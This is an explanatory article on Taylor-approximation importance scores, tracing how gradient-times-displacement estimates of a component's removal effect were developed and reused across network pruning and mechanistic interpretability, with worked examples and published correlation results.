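# Taylor-approximation importance scores in network pruning and interpretability

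## Removing a component and why its effect is estimated

A Taylor-approximation importance score estimates how much a neural network's behaviour would change if one part of it were removed. The score is computed from derivatives of the intact network, so the part doesn't have to be removed. Two fields use such scores. Pruning makes a trained network smaller or faster by deleting parts that contribute little. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes internally, deletes or replaces parts to find out which of them cause a given behaviour. The two fields now have mostly separate literatures and vocabularies, but they started close together. In their 1988 conference paper *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky wanted both to trim units from small networks and to understand those networks by looking at which units mattered.

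### Components, metrics and passes

A neural network passes numbers that describe an input, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens (word fragments) of a text, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training determines the weights. The values the layers produce are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

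A component is any part of a network that a researcher could remove. The smallest is a single weight. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number. In image networks, a feature map is a grid of numbers that marks where in the picture some pattern occurs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. An edge, the connection between two such parts, can also count as a component. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network, and this choice greatly affects how much computation is needed.

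The metric is the single number whose change the researcher measures. In pruning it is usually the training loss, which averages how wrong the network's outputs are over the training examples. Interpretability metrics tend to be narrower. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". A language model gives every candidate next token a raw score, called a logit, and Nanda's metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that only helps the model work out that a name comes next should raise both logits about equally, so its effect largely cancels in the difference.

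A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass starts from the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer in the other direction, which gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every weight and activation at once. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), getting all these derivatives takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the original function once, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs the function has. The main drawback is memory use, because the computer has to store intermediate values from the forward pass.

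### What removal means

Pruning removes components permanently. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), defined deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), pruned whole feature maps by multiplying each map by a gate, 1 to keep it and 0 to prune it. The purpose is to save computation, since the network no longer needs to compute a map whose gate is 0. They cut the image classifier VGG-16 from about 31 billion arithmetic operations to 11.5 billion, and the time for a batch of 16 images on one graphics card fell from 68 to 31 milliseconds. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, fell from 89.3% to 87.0% after some further training.

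Interpretability researchers remove a component for one forward pass, without changing the weights. The usual procedure is activation patching, which overwrites a component's activation with the value it took on a contrasting input and measures the effect exactly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

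*PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts. The model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and its activations are stored. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation, at one layer and position, with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

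Researchers also patch in the other direction, writing the Colosseum value into the Eiffel Tower run and measuring how much less the model favors "Paris". This is closer to removal in the everyday sense, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses it. Nanda patches in the first direction because he considers an activation that can restore an answer by itself stronger evidence than one whose loss does damage. The arithmetic is the same either way, since both directions have a current value, a new value and a metric that changes.

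That gives a definition for both fields. Write a for the component's current value and M for the metric as a function of that value, with the input and the rest of the network's weights held fixed. The replacement value is whatever goes in instead of a. The displacement δ is the replacement value minus a. The exact removal effect is then, in the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*,

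Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Later layers recompute after the removal, so Δ includes all downstream effects. A positive Δ means that removal hurts performance if M is a loss, but helps if M is the logit advantage of the right answer. Many researchers rank components by the absolute value of Δ.

Pruning researchers call a ranking by exact removal effects the oracle. Molchanov and colleagues computed one for a VGG-16 that they had retrained to recognise 200 species of bird. They removed each feature map in turn, ran the training images through the remaining network and recorded the change in loss. In the two layers they plotted, removing many of the maps made almost no difference, removing a few raised the loss a lot, and removing some lowered it. Despite its name, the oracle is exact only for one removal at a time from this particular network. It does not measure what retraining could repair, and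 the effects of removing other maps may change once the first is gone.

### Choosing the replacement value

A transformer has no "off" setting for a component, so something must go into the gap. Three choices are common:

- zero;
- the component's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation);
- its value on another input (resample ablation, or activation patching when the researcher picks that input as a contrast).

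Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 on the current prompt, averages 1.5 over many prompts and has the value 3.0 on the contrasting prompt. Replacing its current value with zero, the average or the contrasting value gives displacements of −2.0, −0.5 and +1.0. If the metric rose by exactly 4 for each unit of the neuron's activation, the removal effects would be −8, −2 and +4. Even the sign of a neuron's importance on a given prompt can therefore depend on the replacement value.

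Zero is the natural choice for pruning, because a deleted weight contributes zero. It is harder to defend for interpretability because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation. The neuron above is usually around 1.5, and the later layers learned to use values near that. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours the mean and resampling for this reason, and also because they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. With the John and Mary prompts, they preserve the grammar that all the prompts share.

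The choice of replacement value can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only a circuit (a subset of components supposed to carry out some behaviour) and replaced the rest of the model. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% under resampling. Part of the reason is that much of what a model computes at a position makes the token it ends up predicting less likely, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those computations too. An estimate from derivatives can't determine which replacement value is right, because both the exact effect and its estimate are calculated for a given δ.

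### The cost of measuring everything

Measuring a component's exact effect takes a separate forward pass on each input, so measuring every component takes as many passes as the number of components times the number of inputs. Mozer and Smolensky gave this as the reason to look for an approximation. Le Cun and colleagues called direct measurement "prohibitively laborious" for a digit recogniser with 2,578 free parameters.

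VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, and the bird dataset has nearly 6,000 training images. One oracle ranking therefore takes about 25 million forward passes, and in principle it must be recomputed after each removal. A brute-force search for the best set of maps to keep would take 2^4224 evaluations, which is infeasible.

Removing every component in turn takes even longer in a language model, because each neuron counts as a separate component at every token position. Kramár and colleagues put the number of neuron components at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model. At a thousand forward passes per second (a generous rate for a model of that size), removing each one would take a month. That covers one pair of prompts, and any claim about the model's general behaviour needs an average over many pairs.

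Measured times on a smaller model show a similar pattern. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Exact patching took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, while the gradient estimate for the same neurons took about 0.3 seconds. For a hundred prompts, exact patching would take about one and a half to three and a half hours and the estimate about half a minute, for just one of the model's many layers.

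Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't help with patching large components on short prompts, where exact measurement is practical. Estimates are needed for fine components, long prompts and large sets of inputs. Nanda illustrates this with a rough calculation for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 25 attention heads in each of 48 layers. A 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position, and measuring each one exactly takes a separate forward pass. Estimating all of them takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Together these use about as much compute as four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times less than exact measurement.

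### The Taylor expansion

The estimate rests on a standard result of calculus. For a smooth function f of one variable,

f(x + δ) − f(x) = f′(x)·δ + ½·f″(x)·δ² + remainder.

The first derivative f′(x) is the slope at x. The second derivative f″(x) is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The remainder is everything else. All the derivatives on the right-hand side are taken at the starting point x, so if the remainder is small, we can use them to predict the value at x + δ without evaluating f there.

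For example, f(x) = x³ has a slope of 12 and a second derivative of 12 at x = 2. The table compares a small step from that point with a step to x = 0.

| Displacement δ | Exact change | Slope term only | Slope and curvature terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.141 | −1.2 | −1.14 |
| −2 (down to zero) | −8 | −24 | 0 |

For the small step, the slope alone estimates the change to within about 5%, and the curvature term removes nearly all of the remaining error. For the step to zero, the slope gives an estimate three times the actual change. Adding the curvature term halves the error but makes the estimate exactly zero, which would wrongly suggest that the component does nothing.

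A network has many components, so a and δ become lists of numbers (vectors). The slopes form a list too, the gradient g, with one entry for each component. The second derivatives form a square table, the Hessian H. The expansion keeps its shape:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = gᵀδ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here gᵀδ multiplies each slope by its component's displacement and adds up the products. The term δᵀHδ multiplies each entry of H by the displacements of the two components it relates, and adds up those products. The diagonal entries of H describe how a component's slope changes as that component moves, and the off-diagonal entries describe how it changes as *another* component moves. For example, if the metric is the product of two activations with values 2 and 3, setting either one to zero lowers it by 6. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 6, because the two slope terms add up to −12 and the off-diagonal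 entries contribute +6.

The second-order term takes far more compute than the first-order term. One backward pass gives the whole gradient, but the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of components. Le Cun and colleagues counted 6.5 million entries for their small digit network, and a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion. Most methods therefore either keep only gᵀδ, which interpretability researchers call attribution patching when δ comes from a contrasting input, or look for efficient ways to compute a small part of H.

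It is not obvious when a derivative taken at the intact network predicts the effect of removing a component. The gradient is exact for infinitesimal changes, but removal is a finite change that sometimes puts the network in a state it never reached on any input during training. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the metric behaves between the intact network and the one with the component removed, and the derivatives are taken only at the intact network.

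## The first-order score in pruning and in interpretability

The first term of the Taylor expansion is the simplest estimate of a removal effect:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ gᵀδ.

The first-order score is the gradient multiplied by the displacement. An attention head's output or a feature map consists of many numbers, so its score is the sum of these products. Researchers have published this score at least half a dozen times since the late 1980s, under different names and sometimes without knowing of the earlier versions. The versions differ mainly in which components they score and which replacement value they assume.

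### A two-neuron example

Suppose two neurons have activations h1 and h2, and the metric is

M = 1 − exp(−(h1 + h2)).

Raising either activation raises M, but M levels off as it nears 1. With h1 = h2 = 2, M is 0.982. Setting h1 to zero while keeping h2 at 2 lowers M to 0.865, so the exact effect of removing h1 is −0.117.

The slope of M with respect to h1 is exp(−(h1 + h2)), which at the current values is exp(−4), or 0.018. Multiplying this by the displacement of −2 gives a first-order score of −0.037. The score has the right sign, but its magnitude is less than a third of the true change because M is much flatter at h1 = 2 than near zero.

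A different replacement value changes the displacement and leaves the slope as it was. Suppose h1 averages 1.5 over many prompts and has the value 3 on a contrasting prompt:

| Replacement value for h1 | Displacement | First-order score | Exact removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −0.037 | −0.117 |
| 1.5 (average) | −0.5 | −0.009 | −0.012 |
| 3 (contrasting prompt) | +1 | +0.018 | +0.012 |

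The score also depends on where we take the slope. Suppose h1 starts at 0 and we restore it to 2, with h2 still at 2. The exact effect is +0.117, the same size as before, but the slope at h1 = 0 is exp(−2), or 0.135, which makes the score +0.271. The score is therefore less than a third of the true effect when we set h1 to 0, and more than twice the true effect when we restore it.

### Scoring a component through a gate

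The oldest version of the score comes from putting an imaginary gate on each component. Call the gate α and let it multiply the component's activation h, so that later layers receive αh. At α = 1 the network is intact, and at α = 0 the component is gone. By the chain rule, the derivative of the metric with respect to the gate at α = 1 is

∂M/∂α = h·∂M/∂h.

Removal changes the gate from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the estimated effect is −h·∂M/∂h. This is the first-order score for replacing h with zero, a displacement of −h. In the two-neuron example, the gate's derivative is 2 × 0.018 = 0.037, so the score is again −0.037.

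Mozer and Smolensky derived their measure of a unit's "relevance" in this way in 1988, calling α the unit's "attentional strength". They wrote the derivative as the limit of the change in error divided by the change in the gate, as the gate approaches 1, without mentioning Taylor series. They then assumed that this ratio stays about the same all the way down to 0, which amounts to assuming that the error is linear in the gate. The gates stay at 1 throughout and are only a notational device.

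They had considered the simpler option of using a unit's outgoing weights, but gave several reasons against it. Large weights can cancel each other out, and the units that receive them may be close to saturation. Weights were also misleading in one of their small test networks, where the first of four inputs determined the answer by itself and the second and third were merely correlated with it (at 0.6 and 0.2). After training, the weights from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly in line with the correlations. The relevance estimates were 0.46 for the first input and at most 0.03 in size for the others. Removing the inputs one at a time also picked out the first.

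Mozer and Smolensky used the same ranking to explain a network. They trained the network to tell "east" trains from "west" trains using seven features, although two well-chosen features are enough. The trained network used nearly all seven. They repeatedly removed the input with the lowest relevance and retrained, until two were left. In all 100 runs, the remaining two inputs gave a correct rule, such as "a long car and a triangular load". Removing inputs at random would have succeeded 9.5% of the time.

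Three decades later, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put the same gate on attention heads. They measured a head's importance as the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to its gate, averaged over examples. They used the chain rule to rewrite this derivative as the head's output multiplied by the gradient at that output, and noted that the resulting score is equivalent to the Taylor score Molchanov and colleagues had published for feature maps. Removing the least important heads first, without retraining, they could cut 20% of the heads from an English–French translation model and 40% from the language model BERT before performance noticeably suffered.

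Pruning researchers still use head importance. The score depends on the head's output and the gradient there, so a head that focuses on one token and a head that averages over many can get similar scores if their outputs are similar. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) therefore combines head importance with a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention.

### Replacement by zero without a gate

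Setting δ = −h in the first-order score gives −h·∂M/∂h without needing the gate, and two groups working on image networks derived it this way.

Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, sped up image networks by computing a layer's output at only some positions in the picture. They chose the positions with the highest "impact", which they calculated by summing the absolute value of activation times gradient over all feature maps and averaging the total over the training images. The average impact was higher near the centre of the picture, where photographs in the ImageNet collection usually have their subject. With some further training, the method made networks such as VGG-16 two to four times faster with a small loss of accuracy.

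Impact estimates the effect of setting a skipped position to zero, but the network fills that position with the value from the nearest position it did compute. Neighbouring values in an image are often similar, so the true change in value may be much smaller than a change to zero. A position with a large activation and a large gradient could therefore have a high impact even if skipping it would do little harm. The first-order score could account for this by using the neighbour's value in place of zero.

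Molchanov and colleagues scored whole feature maps. For each image, they averaged activation times gradient over all positions in a map and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over images. Because they took the absolute value after combining positions, contributions of opposite sign cancel. If a map has two positions that contribute +3 and −3, its score is zero, whereas summing absolute values, as Figurnov and colleagues did, gives 6. Zero is the correct first-order estimate for removing the whole map, because both positions disappear together. The sum of absolute values is an upper bound on that estimate.

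Molchanov and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer, dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, and Michel and colleagues adopted this step. Rescaling preserves the order within a layer, but a rescaled score no longer estimates a change in loss, since it describes a component's importance relative to its layer. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues later developed first- and second-order scores that scale consistently across layers in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019).

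### Weights and activations

The same formula works for a single weight w, whose score for replacement by zero is −w·∂M/∂w. Suppose the weight carries an activation h to a unit in the next layer, and call the unit's summed input z. The weight contributes wh to that sum. The chain rule gives ∂M/∂w = h·∂M/∂z, so

−w·∂M/∂w = −(wh)·∂M/∂z.

The right-hand side is the score for deleting the contribution wh from the sum. Adding up the scores of all the neuron's outgoing weights gives −h·∂M/∂h, the score of the neuron itself. So on a single input to a simple layered network, scoring weights and scoring activations are two ways of dividing up the same quantity.

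First-order scores for activations and weights differ when computed over a dataset. An activation has a different value and gradient on every input, so a researcher can take the absolute value of the score for each input before averaging. A weight has one value for all inputs, and training software normally sums its gradient over a whole batch. Training also pushes that sum toward zero, which is why Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term for weights and relied on curvature.

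### Replacement by the average

A neuron that always outputs 2 carries no information about the input. Replacing its output with zero can still make it look important, because the later layers depend on that 2. Mozer and Smolensky had already noticed that a bias, a constant that a unit adds to its input, could replace a nearly constant unit, but their score didn't use this observation, since it compares the unit with zero.

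Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, built it into the score. The exact quantity, the mean replacement penalty, is the absolute change in loss on each example when a neuron's value gives way to its average, added up over the examples. The estimate, mean replacement saliency, is the absolute value of

(h̄ − h)·∂L/∂h,

where h̄ is the average and L the loss. Evci credits the idea of this estimate to his supervisor, Léon Bottou. A constant neuron now scores exactly zero, as it should. Evci used the score to find "dead" units, which a constant can replace at almost no cost, and removing whole units in this way made a small digit classifier five times smaller.

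We can make this kind of replacement permanent without adding computation when the network runs. If a constant c replaces the neuron's output, it contributes c times the connecting weight to each unit in the next layer. We can add that product to the unit's bias once and then delete the neuron with all its weights. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) applies this step to neurons in transformers. It removes the neurons whose activations vary least and doesn't use the gradient to choose them.

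*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that variance-based pruning, which leaves out the gradient, can keep different neurons in two networks that compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the outputs, but it makes the neuron's variance a hundred times larger. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 and ran variance-based pruning on the original and rescaled networks. The two sets of neurons it kept overlapped about as much as random sets would (0.35, compared with about 0.33 for random choice).

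The first-order score doesn't have this problem. If the activation and its replacement value both grow tenfold, the displacement also grows tenfold and the gradient shrinks tenfold, so their product doesn't change. In the two-neuron example, h1 would become 20 and its slope 0.0018, and the score would still be −0.037. A score that used the gradient alone would have the same problem as variance.

Asiaee's framework also allows the replacement value to be predicted from the remaining neurons, so a neuron that largely duplicates its neighbours can be removed with little effect. The displacement is then the prediction error, and the expansion is the same as for any other replacement value.

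### Replacement by a value from another prompt

The interpretability literature calls the run on which the model gives the answer of interest "clean" and the run on the contrasting prompt "corrupted". For attribution patching from clean to corrupted, the direction Nanda prefers, the score is

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient on the corrupted run.

Kramár and colleagues patch in the opposite direction and take the gradient on the clean run. In both cases the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch. The two directions can give very different estimates even when the exact effects are equal in size, as in the two-neuron example.

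Nanda also describes a variant that needs no second prompt. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that token. Nanda multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and describes the result as a linear approximation to the effect of setting the weight to zero. Molchanov and colleagues used the same product of activation and gradient. The method works on any text in which a head does something interesting, and on the John and Mary prompts it quickly found many of the heads that earlier work had identified. But it may also pick up heads that only help the model work out that a name comes next, because it has no contrasting prompt.

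### Why one backward pass scores every component

Measuring importance exactly is slow because each new value requires recomputing all the later layers. The gradient already provides a linear approximation of how those layers respond.

A neuron affects the metric only through the units it feeds. The derivative of the metric with respect to the neuron's output is therefore the sum, over those units, of the connecting weight times the derivative of the metric with respect to that unit's input. The backward pass starts at the metric and moves back layer by layer, so it has already computed those derivatives when it reaches the neuron. This is efficient because there is only one metric. Computing the effects on a thousand separate outputs would generally take a thousand backward passes.

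For attribution patching, the complete procedure for one pair of prompts is:

1. Run the model on the prompt that will receive the patch, and store its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the first prompt.
4. For each component, subtract the first activation from the second and multiply the difference by the gradient.

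The last step is arithmetic and takes very little time compared with running the model. Replacing an activation with zero doesn't need the second forward pass. Replacing it with its average requires the averages, which a researcher can compute once for the whole dataset. Scoring components on a hundred pairs of prompts takes two hundred forward passes and a hundred backward passes, however many components there are.

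Because the score is linear, researchers can also add scores within a layer or split them into parts. Nanda points out that a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and that an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Adding scores across layers would count some of the effect twice, because an early head's score includes its effect through later heads.

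### Edge attribution patching

A researcher can know which heads matter without knowing which ones pass information to each other. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) therefore treated a transformer as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention) as nodes, and scored its edges. Removing an edge means giving one later component the earlier component's output from the contrasting prompt, while all the others still receive the current output.

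This seems to call for a separate gradient for every edge, and there are far more edges than nodes. The structure of a transformer makes that unnecessary. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from that total. A component's input is thus the sum of everything that earlier components have sent it. A small change to one term of a sum has the same effect as an equal change to the whole sum, so all the edges that enter a component share the gradient at its input. The score for an edge from u to v is

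(u's output on the contrasting prompt − u's current output)ᵀ × (gradient at v's input).

For example, suppose a head u outputs two numbers, which would change by −1 and +2. Suppose also that the gradient is (0.3, 0.1) at the input of a later head v and (0.5, 0) at the input of another head w. The edge from u to v scores −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the edge from u to w scores −0.5. If u has no other outgoing edges, its own score is the sum, −0.6. A researcher who looked only at nodes would know that u matters but not that it matters mostly through w.

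Edge attribution patching computes this score for every edge, takes absolute values and averages over pairs of prompts. It then sorts the edges and keeps the top k as the circuit, where k is chosen by the user. It doesn't test any edge along the way, and it always takes gradients from the intact model, so the ranking doesn't change as edges are removed.

Syed and colleagues tested the method on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Overall, it recovered the edges of those circuits better than ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time by exact patching. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC did better than a refined version of edge attribution patching. On models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while edge attribution patching circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. The two comparisons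 use different standards, since a circuit can contain many of the edges found by hand and still be unable to do the task by itself.

### Borrowing and rediscovery

Some of these versions descend from one another, and others were invented independently. The score may have had two origins, since Mozer and Smolensky mention that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a very similar procedure for individual connections. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) says that later researchers paid too little attention to Mozer and Smolensky's work, and that one of its main insights, that a trained network spreads what it has learned unevenly over its units, has been largely forgotten.

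Molchanov and colleagues compare their 2016 score with Optimal Brain Damage and describe the core idea as the same. They also say that Figurnov and colleagues independently arrived at a similar measure. Michel and colleagues cite both Optimal Brain Damage and the Molchanov paper, and state that their measure of head importance is equivalent to the Molchanov score.

Nanda seems to have reached the formula without drawing on the pruning literature. He developed attribution patching at Anthropic as a faster form of activation patching. His overview of related work covers causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and integrated gradients, but no pruning papers, and he writes that he hadn't come across gradient methods aimed at approximating patching. Since he calls the overview incomplete, this is good evidence that he rediscovered the formula, but not proof.

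The two lines met in an appendix. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced ACDC, needed an existing method to compare it with and chose Michel and colleagues' head importance. They made three changes. They replaced the loss with the metric of the task, scored other components besides heads' outputs, and let the gate blend two activations instead of scaling one. With a as the current activation and a′ as the activation on the contrasting prompt, later layers receive

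αa + (1 − α)a′.

The blended gate αa + (1 − α)a′ gives the intact network at α = 1 and activation patching at α = 0. Its derivative at α = 1 is (a − a′)ᵀ∂M/∂a, and removal again changes the gate by −1, so the estimate is (a′ − a)ᵀ∂M/∂a. Conmy and colleagues noted that their adapted score equals attribution patching apart from the absolute value. The blended gate also gives head importance if a′ is zero and Evci's score if a′ is the average.

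Conmy was also an author of the paper on edge attribution patching, so a formula that had served as a baseline became the main method later the same year. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues acknowledged the older work by crediting the first-order expansion jointly to Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda. Atkinson and Prakash's course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024) describe Michel and colleagues' score as an estimate of the effect of replacing a head's output with its value on corrupted inputs. That is true of the adapted version, but the original score assumed that the output was replaced with zero.

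*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) introduced scores meant to explain which connections between words a transformer relies on, and tested them by pruning attention heads. They did about as well as the Taylor score, although they were designed for interpretability rather than pruning.

### Differences in use

Asiaee argues that pruning and the study of a network's causal structure differ less in the operation they perform than in how they judge the result. Pruning must preserve task performance, while an explanation must predict what the network does when a researcher intervenes on its parts. The table compares the published variants of the shared formula.

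| Version | Component | Replacement value | Sign of the score | Use of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky | unit | zero | kept | remove the lowest |
| Figurnov and colleagues | position in a layer | zero | dropped | skip the lowest |
| Molchanov and colleagues | feature map | zero | dropped | remove the lowest |
| Evci | neuron | average | dropped | remove the lowest |
| Michel and colleagues | attention head | zero | dropped | remove the lowest |
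| Nanda | any activation | value on another prompt | kept | study the highest |
| Syed and colleagues | edge | value on another prompt | dropped | keep the highest |

Pruning researchers average the score over a dataset because the smaller network has to work on all of it. An interpretability researcher may care about a single pair of prompts, or a few dozen that follow one pattern. A head that scores near zero on the John and Mary prompts may be essential for completing computer code, so a low score on those prompts doesn't justify deleting it.

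The sign of the score matters more in interpretability than in pruning. For the John and Mary task, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges from the heads that copy the right name into the answer, since removing these edges lowers the model's preference for that name. Edges from a group of heads that reduce this preference had mostly positive scores. Without the sign, both kinds of edge would rank at the top of the same list. In pruning, Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy when they ignored the sign and removed the components with the smallest effect in either direction than when they favored components whose removal should lower the loss. Evci found the same for individual weights. He suggests that weights with little effect either way also depend less on one another, so removing many of them together does less harm.

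Researchers choose which end of the ranking to use based more on their question than on their field. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) uses Michel and colleagues' score unchanged but removes the *most* important heads for each task to test whether different tasks rely on different heads.

In both pruning and interpretability, underestimating a component's importance does more harm than overestimating it. If an unimportant component gets a high score, pruning keeps it unnecessarily, and an interpretability researcher uses one forward pass to find out that it does nothing. If an important component gets a low score, pruning removes it, but the jump in loss reveals the mistake and retraining may repair the damage. An interpretability researcher who tests only the highest-scoring components never tests this one, so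 the mistake goes unnoticed. In the two-neuron example, h1 is underestimated in this way. Another component with a true effect of −0.05 and an accurate score would rank above h1, although removing h1 does more than twice as much damage.

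## How closely first-order scores match exact removal

In the two-neuron example, the first-order score was less than a third of the exact effect in one direction and more than twice the exact effect in the other. Researchers measure the error in a real network by removing each component in turn, scoring the same components from the gradient and comparing the two lists. Published results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, partly because some researchers compare the order of the components and others compare the sizes of the effects. Scores can put the components in the right order even when most of the estimated sizes are wrong.

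### Rankings of feature maps

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues ranked the feature maps of VGG-16 and a smaller image classifier, AlexNet, by exact removal effect, ignoring the sign, and again by first-order score. They retrained both networks on photographs of birds or flowers, and also tested AlexNet on ImageNet, its original training data. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

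| Network and images | Within layers | Across layers, raw | Across layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The within-layer figures are averages over the separate layers. A correlation of 0.73 is useful but far from exact, because the score accounts for only about half of the variation in the exact ranks (0.73² ≈ 0.53). The correlation also varies widely between layers. In VGG-16 on birds, it was 0.95 in the first layer, fell to 0.54 in the eighth and rose to 0.77 in the thirteenth and last.

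Two measures that require less computation did worse on the same network. Ranking maps by their mean activation gave a within-layer correlation of 0.56, and ranking them by the size of their weights gave 0.27, so the gradient added information. But on AlexNet with ImageNet, weight size reached 0.57, practically the same as the first-order score's 0.58, even though computing it requires no data.

### Comparing scores from different layers

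The raw score nearly failed when Molchanov and colleagues ranked all of VGG-16's maps in one list. They observed that the scale of raw scores varies with depth but didn't explain why. A likely cause is that their formula averages activation times gradient over the positions in a map. Removing a map removes all its positions, so the first-order estimate of the effect is the sum, and the average is too small by a factor equal to the number of positions.

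That factor is the same for every map in a layer, so it doesn't affect rankings within the layer, but it does affect comparisons between layers. For an image 224 pixels wide, a map in VGG-16's first layer has 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, and a map in its last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 = 196. Suppose removing a first-layer map would raise the loss by 0.5 and removing a last-layer map would raise it by 0.01, and that the sums estimate both correctly. The averages are then about 0.00001 and 0.00005, so the last-layer map looks five times as important as the first-layer map when it is actually one-fiftieth as important. In the exact measurements, the typical map's importance tended to fall with depth, so an error in this direction would badly distort the ranking across layers.

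Dividing each score by the root of its layer's summed squared scores removes this factor, because the number of positions appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For VGG-16 on the birds dataset, this raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.73. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores worked almost as well (0.71).

Normalisation makes the squared scores in every layer add up to the same total, so it removes real differences in importance between layers as well as false ones. This can make a score worse if its scale was already sensible. Across VGG-16's layers on birds, normalisation lowered the correlation for Optimal Brain Damage's second-order score from 0.65 to 0.60. For weight size on AlexNet with ImageNet, it lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.44.

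Molchanov and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2019 paper by scoring a gate that multiplies the whole map. The derivative with respect to the gate sums the contributions of all positions, so the score estimates a change in loss in every layer and needs no rescaling. They squared both the score and the exact effect, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values.

They tested three networks trained on ImageNet by setting each filter (the weights that produce one feature map) to zero in turn and measuring the loss on a few thousand images. Their main result is a Spearman correlation above 93% across all layers.

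| Network | Within layers | Across layers | Across layers, 2016 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.287 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.472 |

The correlations within layers are lower for all three networks. If layers differ greatly in importance, a score can do well across layers mostly by ranking the layers correctly. The 2016 score on VGG11-BN is an extreme case, with a correlation of 0.968 across layers but 0.581 within them. The within-layer figure is the relevant one for a researcher choosing which maps to remove from a particular layer.

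Molchanov and colleagues also reported Pearson correlations, which compare values instead of ranks. These exceeded 0.92 across layers for ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. Their conclusion that they could "almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron" goes further than these correlations justify. A Pearson correlation stays the same if every prediction is ten times too large, so a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right. A few very important filters can also dominate it, especially when the values are squared.

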